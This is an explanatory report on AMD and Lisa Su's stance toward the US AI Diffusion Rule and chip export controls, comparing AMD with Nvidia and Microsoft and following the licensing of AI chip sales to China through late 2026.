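# AMD and Lisa Su on the AI Diffusion Rule and chip export controls

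## The AI Diffusion Rule and what it meant for AMD

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), led by chair and chief executive Lisa Su, is an American company that designs processors for personal computers, servers and game consoles. It also designs AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, and sells them to data centres under the name Instinct. AMD is far behind Nvidia in AI accelerators. In April 2025, the US government restricted the chips that both companies had been selling to China. Nvidia expected a charge of about $5.5 billion and AMD one of up to $800 million, NBC Miami reported, which gives a rough idea of the gap between them.

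On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued a regulation usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required companies to get a government export licence to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, days after Su told a Senate committee that she welcomed its end but accepted that some controls are necessary.

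BIS wanted to keep the largest clusters of AI chips, and the most advanced models trained on them, away from China and other states that might use them for weapons, cyberattacks or mass surveillance. It also wanted trusted buyers elsewhere to continue getting American technology, so that "the world's AI runs on American rails", as the White House put it in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

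### How the rule worked

Before 2025, US chip controls were essentially limited to China and a few other countries, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The new rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to buyers in any country, unless one of several exceptions applied.

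Whether a chip counted as advanced depended mainly on its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. The rule covered every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance was high enough for their area. BIS justified applying the rule worldwide by citing the risk of diversion, in which controlled chips are passed to buyers who are not allowed to have them. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not buy at home.

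The restrictions on a buyer depended on its location and on where its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. Eighteen allies faced few restrictions: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. A buyer in any of them needed no licence as long as it certified, among other things, that it would not pass the chips on to companies outside the group. A German subsidiary of an Indian company did not qualify, because its parent was headquartered outside the group.

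Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, faced the tightest restrictions. BIS would review applications to export chips to them under a "presumption of denial", which comes close to a ban. The rule left the existing restrictions on them unchanged.

The remaining countries, roughly 120, fell in between. *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), a guide to the rule by the law firm Perkins Coie, calls this group Tier 2. It included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal, along with India, Israel, Switzerland and Singapore. Each Tier 2 country could install chips totalling up to 790 million TPP under ordinary licences from 2025 through 2027. BIS would review applications with a presumption of approval until a country reached its cap, then refuse them. A government that gave the United States suitable security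 assurances could double its cap.

Buyers could get chips without using up the cap in two ways. The first was through small orders. Any buyer outside the embargoed countries could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence if the exporter shipped directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders, such as those from universities and medical institutions, to fit under this limit.

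The other way was for a data-centre operator to win BIS's approval in advance. Approval meant an intensive application and strict standards for cybersecurity, staff and suppliers, and it came in two kinds:

- A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could seek a "universal" approval and build in any country without an embargo. It could place no more than 25% of its AI computing power in tier-two countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
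- A company from any country without an embargo could seek a "national" approval, good for one country at a time. Its allowance there rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5.064 billion in 2027. BIS chose those figures to hold such operators about twelve months behind the cluster size that it thought the most advanced models would need.

BIS confirmed in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that chips going to approved operators would not count against a country's cap, which made the cap much less restrictive than it sounded. With American vetting, a tier-two country with a single nationally approved operator could have reached about 5.85 billion TPP by 2027, more than seven times the basic cap.

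The rule also controlled some AI models for the first time, requiring a licence to export the weights (the numerical parameters a model learns in training) of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Perkins Coie, that was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models at the time. Open models, whose weights are published, were exempt, and so were closed models no better than the best open ones. These controls mostly affected AI developers and affected chipmakers only indirectly, by covering closed models trained abroad on controlled chips, including AMD's.

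A less noticed exception mattered more to AMD, which relies on other firms to manufacture, assemble, package and test its products. It let private companies outside the embargoed countries receive controlled chips for development, production or storage without those shipments counting toward the caps. Without it, AMD's unfinished goods could have counted against the allowance of any tier-two country they passed through.

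### The caps counted in chips

A cap of 790 million TPP means little until one divides it by a real product. Nvidia's specifications for the H100, the standard AI accelerator of 2023 and 2024, give about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. (The advertised figure is twice that, because it assumes a shortcut called sparsity that the TPP measure leaves out.) Multiplying by 8 bits gives a TPP of about 15,800. AMD's rival chip, the MI300X, performs about 2,615 trillion such operations a second, for a TPP of about 20,900. The cap therefore works out at

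790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s, or 790,000,000 ÷ 20,900 ≈ 38,000 MI300Xs.

Official figures are consistent with both numbers. The White House equated the small-order limit of 26.9 million TPP with about 1,700 advanced chips, which implies 15,800 TPP per chip. Its "advanced GPU" was therefore evidently very similar to an H100. BIS (2026) put the MI325X, a later AMD chip with the same peak computing speed as the MI300X, at just under 21,000 TPP. The other limits can be converted to chip counts in the same way.

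| Limit | TPP | Nvidia H100s | AMD MI300Xs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 1,300 |
| Country cap, 2025–27 | 790 million | 50,000 | 38,000 |
| Country cap after security assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 76,000 |
| Nationally approved operator, 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 | 242,000 |

The figures in the last column favour neither maker. A country that filled its cap with MI300Xs would have had fewer chips than one that filled it with H100s, but the same computing power by the government's measure.

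AMD and Nvidia would have shared each country's cap. Every accelerator that Nvidia sold under licence in Poland, for example, would have left less of the cap for AMD, and once it was used up BIS would have turned both companies away. Buyers with a fixed ration of computing power might have used all of it on the market leader, or they might have compared suppliers more carefully. BIS never enforced the caps, so there is no evidence either way. It seems clear that AMD had less to lose than Nvidia in existing tier-two sales but at least as much to lose in future ones, since a company trying to gain market share needs markets that are still open.

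### China, the MI308 and an $800 million charge

The largest export-control cost that AMD reported in spring 2025 came from the older, separate controls on China, not from the AI Diffusion Rule.

BIS first required licences to export advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. It tightened the technical limits a year later, partly to cover chips that Nvidia had designed to stay below the original ones. After each round, AMD and Nvidia adjusted their products to fall just below the limits while remaining useful for AI work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). AMD made the MI308 accelerator for the Chinese market to fit the limits then in force.

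In April 2025 the government closed that route too, by requiring a licence to export the MI308 to China and the other embargoed countries, or to companies with headquarters there. AMD disclosed the requirement in its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors. It planned to apply for licences but warned that it might not get them. It expected charges of up to about $800 million for inventory, purchase commitments and related reserves, mostly for chips made for customers who could no longer buy them.

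When AMD reported its results in early May, it also forecast that sales lost to the requirement would reduce its 2025 revenue by about $1.5 billion, including $700 million in the second quarter (Counterpoint Research, *AMD Revenues Up 36% YoY in Q1 2025*, 2025). It still expected second-quarter revenue of about $7.4 billion, with a gross margin of 43% instead of the 54% it would have had without the charge (AMD, 2025).

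The forecast was close. In August, AMD (2025) reported about $800 million in inventory and related charges for the quarter and an operating loss of $134 million. Without the MI308 charges, it would have had a healthy operating profit. Revenue still reached a record $7.7 billion, as growth elsewhere made up for the sales lost to the restriction.

The AI Diffusion Rule and the licence requirement for AMD's MI308 were separate measures, though their timing makes them easy to confuse. AMD disclosed the MI308 charge in April, Su testified soon after, and the government then dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May. The repeal did not affect the MI308, which stayed under its own licence requirement until BIS approved sales to China that August in return for a share of the proceeds. For AMD, the repeal mattered because of its customers in places like India, the Gulf and eastern Europe.

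### A repeal that took eighteen months

The Biden administration had issued the rule despite objections from chip executives, who expected it to hold back development, and European Union officials, who worried about access to chips (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply, which left the next administration to decide what to do about it.

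News of the planned repeal came just before Su appeared at a Senate hearing on 8 May. In a statement quoted in Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised "a much simpler rule" in its place. The official announcement, made on 12 and 13 May, called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and presented the repeal as a way to keep the United States at the forefront of AI.

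A press release cannot legally repeal a regulation, however. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gives the clearest account of what BIS had and had not done. BIS published two versions of its announcement, one dated 12 May saying that the Commerce Department had "initiated" a rescission and one dated 13 May saying that it had "announced" one. Neither amounted to a rescission. BIS had told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and had promised to issue a formal notice and a replacement later.

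In June 2025, Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee that she would advise a client to comply with the rules as published. "Either fix it or don't," she said, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

BIS left the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule in its regulations for well over a year. It sent a draft final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May 2026, GAO found that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also concluded that the decision not to enforce it was a rule that had to be submitted to Congress before it could take effect. The Commerce Department disagreed, arguing that it had only told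 the public how it intended to use its discretion. On 7 August, the exception for the 18 allies still appeared in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, under *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*.

The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026, in a regulation that BIS (2026) presented as a measure against remote access to American chips by Chinese companies through data centres in third countries. The regulation removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It keeps the exception for chip manufacturing that companies like AMD depend on, and the worldwide reach of an older provision that applies US controls to chips made abroad with American technology.

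Whether the November rule counts as the promised replacement depends partly on the definition. It goes back to licensing by named country and by use. It restores the licence requirements that applied to certain groups of countries before 2025, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exemption for qualifying American-owned buyers. It also requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 570 MI300Xs) to companies from China or another embargoed country. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

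## What Lisa Su told the Senate in May 2025

### Before the hearing

AMD does not appear to have made its own public statement when BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's trade association, responded the same day. In *SIA Statement on Biden Administration Action Imposing New Export Controls* (2025), its president, John Neuffer, said the group was "deeply disappointed" by such a large policy change.

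AMD addressed its own comments to investors, warning in its annual report for 2024 that US controls on AI chips "have been and may again be very broad". It said the controls could close whole markets to it, in China or elsewhere, disrupt its manufacturing and testing, and limit what customers could do with chips they had already bought. AMD also said it had "no assurances" that BIS would not restrict a chip designed to stay under the limits. In April 2025, BIS restricted one such chip, the MI308. Companies write these general warnings to cover every eventuality, so it is hard to tell from them what AMD thought of any particular rule.

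Su was more forthcoming on 6 May, two days before the hearing, when AMD discussed its quarterly results with analysts. Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked how the limits on China and the AI Diffusion Rule, whose compliance date was nine days away, affected AMD's estimate of a $500 billion market for AI accelerators. According to Investing.com's *Earnings call transcript* (2025), Su replied that AMD had "always expected" some limits on selling leading-edge chips to China and had allowed for them in the estimate. She seemed more worried about the AI Diffusion Rule. She did not ask for its repeal, but said that it called for "a very fine balance" and that AMD was working with the government on it, because American companies wanted the rest of the world to use them as "the primary platform".

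On the same call, she mentioned AMD's partnership with G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, to build a large AI computing facility in France with Instinct accelerators. AMD had announced the partnership in February. She did not connect it with the rule, but it shows what AMD had at stake. The rule had an exemption for favoured allies, which included France but not the Emirates. If G42 itself had bought the chips, the exemption would not have applied, even for a site in France, because G42 has its headquarters in the Emirates.

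### The written statement

The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation heard four witnesses on 8 May: Su, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave and Brad Smith of Microsoft. *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the committee's official record, shows that the Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, and the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell, had together urged the Biden administration not to adopt the AI Diffusion Rule. Cruz opened the hearing by welcoming President Trump's confirmation that he planned to rescind it.

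Su therefore had no need to argue for repeal. The open question was what would replace the rule, which the administration had not decided. Jon Peddie Research's *Trump defuses the AI diffusion rule* cited people familiar with the plans who expected the replacement to strengthen chip controls internationally.

In *Testimony for the Record*, her written statement for the hearing, Su (2025) set out five national priorities. Export controls came fifth, after faster innovation, open technical standards, domestic chip manufacturing and talent, and she gave them four sentences. She described the government as still considering "policies like AI diffusion" and asked for rules that were "clear, consistent, and aligned with both competitiveness and security". She warned that, without access to American platforms, international partners would "adopt alternatives that may be less advanced today but will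 mature over time".

Su's written statement is mild, as a company's might be if it expected to live with some version of the rule. She may have finished it before the news of the repeal, but that does not fully explain the mildness, since Smith's written statement also treated the rule as pending and still asked outright for an end to the caps.

### What she said in the room

Su first addressed export controls when Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, asked how to keep AI investment in America. She said the rules "should just be simple, easy to follow, easy to enforce" and should let American platforms become the foundation for AI. Sheehy then asked whether companies were weighing America against China. Su replied that some would if American technology was hard to get, because "there is a hunger for AI and they will choose what is available". She said that if China was available, that would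 be an outcome "we would not like to see".

Cantwell wanted a more exclusive arrangement, a "tech NATO" in which five technologically advanced democracies would set the rules and tell other countries whom to buy from. When she asked Su how the United States could protect its objectives while exporting more aggressively, Su said that allies should get American technology "with the appropriate controls in place". She added that she meant allies "in the very broadest sense". That presumably included many of the tier-two countries, though she named none.

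Cruz asked each witness who was winning the AI race. Su said America was ahead in chips, but China was catching up despite the restrictions on it, "because there are many ways to do things". She returned to this point when Cruz asked about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose AI models had attracted much attention that year. She said that engineers working under constraints find other methods, and that Americans had learned a few things from DeepSeek.

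Su gave her clearest account of why exports matter after answering a question about talent from Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat. Kim had earlier asked Smith and Altman whether the race was really about adoption in other countries, and Su returned to that subject. "When we lead and more people adopt that means more developers," she said, and those developers improve the technology, which increases the lead. She called this a "very vicious positive cycle", evidently meaning a virtuous one.

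In the last minutes of the hearing, Cruz asked Su what, if anything, should replace the AI Diffusion Rule. He said Nvidia wanted American chips everywhere, even in China, while others wanted to restrict at least the most advanced processors. Su agreed that "some restrictions are necessary" for national security. She said AMD was "happy to see the rescinding as well" and saw a chance to simplify the rules. She wanted a policy with "some stability" that would allow allies to use the best American technology and require them to protect it. "The devil is in the details," she added, and said the industry would need to work with the administration and Congress on recommendations.

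Su had a commercial reason to ask for stability. She told another senator that a chip takes several years to develop. AMD also has to start production long before the sale. On the 6 May call, its finance chief, Jean Hu, said the company had to start making wafers right away for accelerators it would sell in the third and fourth quarters. If the government changes the rules before the chips are sold, AMD can be left with chips that it designed for one market and cannot easily sell in another, as had just happened with the MI308.

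### The written answers

Six senators sent Su written questions after the hearing, but none asked what should replace the rule. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, came closest when he asked how AMD kept its products from falling into the wrong hands.

Su's reply, printed in the Senate Commerce Committee record, describes AMD's system for controlling exports. Every order has to pass an export review, and software blocks sales to people and organisations on government sanctions lists, as well as exports to prohibited places and for prohibited uses. AMD screens potential customers with commercial databases that the US government also uses, and investigates further if it finds warning signs. It collects point-of-sale records for customers who buy through a distributor or another intermediary. Specialists in six countries run the system, and all employees take yearly training.

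Schatz also asked how to make sure AMD's competitors did the same. Su suggested encouraging them to do so and giving the government enough resources to monitor compliance and apply the rules consistently. She did not propose a legal minimum for customer checks.

Su was much less willing to discuss what the controls were for. When asked to name the greatest national security threat from China's use of AI, she wrote that AMD was "not in a position to identify or prioritize national security threats". When asked what to do about such threats, she pointed to the existing export regulations and AMD's compliance with them. A chipmaker may be right to leave these judgments to others, but Su also wanted industry to help write the rules, and it is hard to advise on where a limit should fall without some view of the danger it is meant to prevent.

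In an answer to Cantwell that touched on tracing chips, Su said she thought standards for cybersecurity and the provenance of silicon (the record has "providence") worked best when the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, developed them with industry. Provenance standards help buyers know where a chip came from, while export enforcers mostly need to know where it went.

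### The adoption argument

Su never laid out her case for wide exports in one place. Assembled from her statements and answers, it goes roughly like this:

1. The more people adopt American AI chips, the more developers work with them.
2. Those developers improve the technology, which extends America's lead.
3. Buyers who cannot get American chips will use what they can get, including Chinese chips.
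4. Rival chips are worse today but will improve as people use them.

Turning away a willing buyer therefore hurts the United States twice, because its own chips lose a user and a competitor's chips gain one. If so, the government should restrict exports only where it has a strong security reason.

The link between developers and better technology is plausible, because an AI accelerator is of little use without software. On the 6 May call, Su said AMD had given outside developers more access to Instinct chips so they could build and test updates to its software every night. By then, more than two million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, could run on AMD hardware without modification.

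The argument is weaker against this particular rule, which would have rationed chips to most buyers instead of shutting them out. Su's warning about buyers who cannot get American chips applied directly only to countries that reached their caps. Smith argued at the hearing that a government planning for the next decade would start looking for other suppliers well before it reached its cap. Su could have made the same point but did not. She also did not estimate how many buyers would switch or how good the alternatives were.

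Her remarks on DeepSeek create another difficulty, because if Chinese engineers can make rapid progress under constraints, Chinese technology may improve whether or not buyers in Poland or India adopt it. Foreign customers would presumably still speed up that progress by bringing in money and developers, but her remarks suggest they are only one source of it, and perhaps not the main one.

The phrase "U.S. platforms" is also imprecise, because it covers companies that compete with one another. A developer in Singapore who writes software for Nvidia's chips strengthens an American platform without necessarily helping AMD. In its annual report, AMD complained that Nvidia's practices can limit customers' ability to choose other companies' products. This may be why Su paired wide exports with open standards, which she ranked second among her priorities. Where hardware and software from different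 makers work together, AMD has a better chance of benefiting from demand that Nvidia helped create. She told Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, that open standards also help security, because users are "not dependent on a single ecosystem".

### What she left open

Su mainly asked for a simple rule, but a simple rule can be strict or loose. Much of the AI Diffusion Rule's complexity came from exceptions that loosened it, such as those for small orders, approved data-centre operators and chip manufacturing. BIS could have simplified the rule by deleting them, which would have hurt AMD. A total ban on exporting powerful chips would also be simple, as would a short list of forbidden countries with no limits on anyone else.

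Su did not say which chips the government should restrict. A limit at the AI Diffusion Rule's level would have kept AMD's main AI products under licence, while one set just above the best chips of 2025 would have exempted them all until the next generation arrived. Unlike Su, Altman distinguished between uses. He wanted to keep training of the most important models in the United States and build data centres abroad for inference, which means running models after training.

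Su gave only a broad definition of allies. It leaves open whether a government that buys from both America and China would count, and what a country would have to do to lose its access.

In her answers to Schatz, Su explained how AMD checks its customers, but not how anyone would find out where a chip is a year after its sale. AMD had acknowledged in its annual report that distributors' stock sometimes reaches the "gray market", outside its authorised channels, where the risk of resale to prohibited users is higher. The passage concerns AMD's products in general and does not show that Instinct accelerators were reaching China, but it does show that AMD knew the limits of checking buyers at the point of sale. A rule that is "easy to enforce" would need some way to monitor chips after they are sold, such as inspections, reports from data centres or technology that locates the chips.

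Su's adoption argument also applies to China, which Cruz had all but invited her to discuss. China has many AI developers, and by her reasoning, refusing to supply them pushes them towards Chinese chips and helps those chips improve. To justify limits there, she needed to add that the military or intelligence risk outweighs this disadvantage, and to say for which chips. She accepted the general principle when she agreed that some restrictions were necessary, and on the 6 May call she had treated limits on leading-edge chips for China as something to plan around. She did not tell the senators whether American companies should be free to sell China weaker chips. She also did not mention the MI308, although she had discussed the new restriction on it with analysts two days earlier.

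## How AMD's stance compared with Nvidia's

### Nvidia's case

Nvidia attacked the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, the day BIS issued it. In a statement on Nvidia's website, Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach". He wrote that the government had wisely let companies design and sell mainstream computers and software as they saw fit, and that the spread of American technology had brought growth at home and abroad. He said the new rule threatened to "squander America's hard-won technological advantage".

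Finkle also objected to how the Biden administration had made the rule, calling it a "200+ page regulatory morass", "drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". Congress had not voted on it, and BIS had issued it as an interim final rule, which lets an agency act before considering public comments. But the plan was known before it came out, and chip executives, European officials and the two leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee had all objected to it.

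Finkle's boldest claim was that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", partly because it covered technology already found in gaming PCs. The point about gaming has some merit. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, is among the Nvidia products that the US government will normally not license for China, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). But it was Nvidia's top gaming card of its generation, and the rule's caps were meant to limit large data centres. Finkle did not address BIS's main reason for a worldwide rule, which was the risk of chips being diverted through other countries.

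Finkle praised the first Trump administration twice, for letting American industry "compete and win on merit without compromising national security", and for showing that America wins by sharing its technology. Trump was to return to office a week later, well before exporters had to comply with the rule, so he was probably writing mainly for the new administration. His praise also shows that he did not reject every export control, since Trump's first administration had imposed some on Chinese technology companies.

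Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that the company should be allowed to sell more to China, which Finkle's statement did not ask for. On an earnings call in spring 2025, Huang complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U ...", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). He argued that Chinese customers who could buy American chips would come to depend on them, whereas a ban would force Chinese chipmakers to innovate and make them stronger competitors abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule left the existing restrictions on China unchanged, and its repeal did not reopen that market.

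### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft, which buys AI chips and rents out computing power, took a third position. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's record of the 8 May hearing, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed dropping the caps on tier-two countries but keeping security standards for data centres. Customers in Poland or India could then have bought as much computing power as they liked, provided the chips were in data centres that met the standards.

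Smith was more specific than either chipmaker. Finkle had attacked the whole rule without naming any part worth keeping, and Su had asked for a simpler rule without saying what to cut. Smith's proposal separated the rule's limits on how many chips a country could have from its conditions on who could hold them.

Smith's plan also suited Microsoft, which already ran large, well-guarded data centres and could meet strict standards more easily than a small local competitor. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, Microsoft would have been a likely candidate for the "universal" approval that let American operators build in most countries. Caps on the share of their computing power that these operators could place abroad would still have limited Microsoft. For AMD, the plan would have been better than the original rule but worse than full repeal, because some potential customers would presumably have failed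 to meet the standards.

### Differences of manner and of substance

Nvidia spoke out four months before AMD did. Nvidia's Finkle condemned the rule while its future was still uncertain, and Su welcomed its end only after the president had confirmed that he planned to rescind it. Nvidia therefore took more of a political risk, though not a very large one, since the administration it was criticizing had a week left in office. AMD's delay does not show that it liked the rule any better, because the chip industry's trade association had already objected and the Senate committee chose the date of Su's hearing.

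AMD's tone was clearly milder than Nvidia's, partly because of the setting. Finkle was a lobbyist writing a public attack, while Su was answering senators from both parties, at least one of whom, Cantwell, wanted firm rules on where chips ended up. But Su also sounded milder than Huang on their earnings calls that spring, which are a fairer comparison because both chief executives were talking to investors about markets they had just lost. Huang complained about the closure of China, while Su said that AMD had "always expected" some limits there and had allowed for them in its forecasts.

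The two companies were closer than they sounded on whether the government should restrict chips at all. Su said that "some restrictions are necessary". Nvidia's Finkle did not say this, but he praised an earlier policy for protecting national security, and so accepted security as a legitimate aim. Neither named a chip that the government should keep from a particular buyer. Su's concession committed AMD to little, because it was compatible with almost any policy short of abolishing export controls.

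The most important public difference between the companies was over sales to China. Huang asked for access to the Chinese market, and Su did not, even when Cruz mentioned Nvidia's position in his question to her. But their reasoning was much the same, because Huang applied to China what Su had said about buyers in general and about engineers working under constraints.

AMD and Nvidia had also behaved alike in developing comparable chips, the MI308 and the H20, both of which the government restricted in April 2025. AMD's plan to apply for licences suggests that it too wanted to sell accelerators to China, but preferred to seek permission quietly.

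AMD's differences from Nvidia in timing and tone were matters of style, and Su's acceptance of some restrictions mostly was too. Her silence on China might have been a substantive difference if AMD had been willing to give up that market, but its conduct suggests it wasn't. In spring 2025, the clearest substantive disagreement was between Microsoft, which wanted to keep part of the rule, and Nvidia, which defended none of it. AMD could have accepted either keeping part of the rule or dropping it entirely.

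### Why AMD may have been quieter

AMD's reasons for restraint have to be inferred, and the simplest is its market position. Nvidia sold far more AI accelerators, so it had more to lose from the rule and more reason to pay for a campaign against it. AMD would benefit from repeal whether or not it joined in, so it could leave the campaign to Nvidia and stay on good terms with officials who might write the replacement.

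AMD's business in China gave it another reason for caution. Chinese customers, including those in Hong Kong, accounted for about $7.75 billion, or 22.4%, of its fiscal 2025 revenue, according to China Money Network's *AMD Shares Slide as China Firmware Allegations Put Lisa Su Under Scrutiny* (2026). Those figures imply total revenue of about $34.6 billion. In May 2025, AMD expected the new restriction on the MI308 to cost it about $1.5 billion in sales that year, a little over 4% of its revenue for the year. Most of its Chinese revenue therefore presumably came from other products, such as processors for personal computers and servers.

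A company in that position could lose more from a quarrel with either government than from the loss of one accelerator. It could anger Congress by lobbying loudly for sales to China, or Beijing by calling loudly for controls. The figures are consistent with AMD's preference for quiet but don't prove it, since a company that earns more than a fifth of its revenue in a market also has good reason to fight for that market.

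AMD's support for open technical standards may also have made it awkward for the company to argue as Nvidia did. Su had told Senator Peters that users of open systems are "not dependent on a single ecosystem", whereas Huang's case for selling to China relied on Chinese developers depending on American technology and finding it hard to leave.

These two arguments are hard to combine. If open standards let a customer switch easily from Nvidia to AMD, they may also let it switch from AMD to Huawei, the Chinese maker of Ascend AI accelerators. Su could reply that American companies would keep their customers by making better products, and she did say that openness speeds up innovation. But customers who stay for better products can leave more easily than the dependent customers Huang described, so Su had less reason to promise that wide exports would tie other countries to American technology.

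### From the hearing to the licences of 2026

The difference between the companies narrowed within months. In August 2025, both agreed to an unusual deal with the Trump administration, under which BIS would license Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 for China and each company would give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

The 15% revenue-sharing deal reopened a market that had been closed to AMD for four months, but it fell short of the "clear, consistent" policy that Su had requested in May. A revenue share does not make a chip less useful to the Chinese military, so it is difficult to explain as a security measure. If the chips were safe enough to sell, the licence requirement had little purpose. Su could defend accepting the deal as the only way back into the market, but it was not simple or obviously stable.

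In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States. He said the same approach would apply to AMD. In January 2026, BIS made the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips eligible for case-by-case review, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). BIS had previously reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial.

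AMD's MI325X is more powerful than Nvidia's H200 by total processing performance (TPP), the government's measure of computing power. The H200's TPP is about three-quarters of the MI325X's and the same as the older H100's, though the H200 has more memory than the H100.

Applicants must meet several conditions. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026), the Chinese buyer must have procedures for complying with export rules, including checks on its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips' performance and security. Mills adds that the sales carry a 25% tariff and a 50% cap on volume. BIS measures the cap against the company's US sales of the same product, so a company with larger US sales can export more, which probably favours Nvidia.

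Su was by then more open about AMD's interest in China. On 18 May 2026, two days after Trump ended a state visit to China, she met Vice Premier He Lifeng, the country's most senior economic and trade official, in Beijing. She told him that AMD was willing to keep expanding its operations in China and to invest more, according to The Next Web's *AMD's Lisa Su meets China's vice premier in Beijing as chip diplomacy* (2026).

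Foreign executives often make such promises to Chinese officials, and Su gave no figure and named no product. Her promise does not show that she was asking for looser US controls. But in Beijing she was speaking to China as a host and a market, after describing it only as a competitor at the Senate hearing a year earlier.

AMD's strategy in China has also come to fit the argument about adoption that Su made to the Senate. As Nvidia retreated from the high end of the Chinese market, AMD worked on AI-capable personal computers, local developer communities and partnerships with universities, according to DIGITIMES's *AMD pivots to China developer ecosystems as Nvidia retreats* (2026). Su had not told the senators whether her point about developers applied to those in China, but AMD evidently considers them valuable.

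### Approved but not shipped

In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published figures on the licences. From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved exports of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had requested, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on a Pentagon list of businesses that it says have ties to the Chinese military.

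These numbers are large compared with the AI Diffusion Rule's caps. If Tencent's chips were all H200s, they would total about 2.4 billion TPP, three times what the rule would have let a tier-two country such as India install under ordinary licences over three years. The total would be much lower if the chips were weaker models such as the H20.

The committee's records, however, mark the entries "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). AMD had approval for 300,000 chips, none of which had shipped by 20 November, according to Caixin's *AMD遭做空股价跌近8% 美众议院披露其对华芯片出口数据* (2026). If those are among the more than 879,000 chips, AMD received about a third of the approvals, far more than its small share of the accelerator market would suggest. That makes it hard to treat selling to China as mainly Nvidia's cause.

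Chinese policy may be as much a reason for the lack of shipments as US policy. China has been steering its companies towards domestic suppliers, and the research firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market to fall from roughly 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, Mills reports.

Nvidia later said that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China, even though it had approval to do so. It said this in November 2026, during the 11 days between the announcement of Huang's resignation over his personal conduct and his reinstatement.

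Huang kept arguing for the sales after his return. ABC News reported that, in written remarks to House members on 1 December, he said banning all chip sales to China would push it to build up its own industry, but accepted that national security required some boundaries.

Two days later, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job was to comply fully. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he also described Nvidia's compliance team, its checks on customers and a new board committee on export controls. He said that until recently he had not seen Nvidia's place in geopolitics clearly enough.

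Much of this resembles Su's written answers of 2025, in which she accepted the government's authority over security and described AMD's own checks. Huang had strong reasons to be conciliatory, since senators were questioning him about smuggled chips and his relationship with a woman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence. His tone had become more like Su's, but he had not dropped his argument for selling to China.

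### The AI OVERWATCH Act

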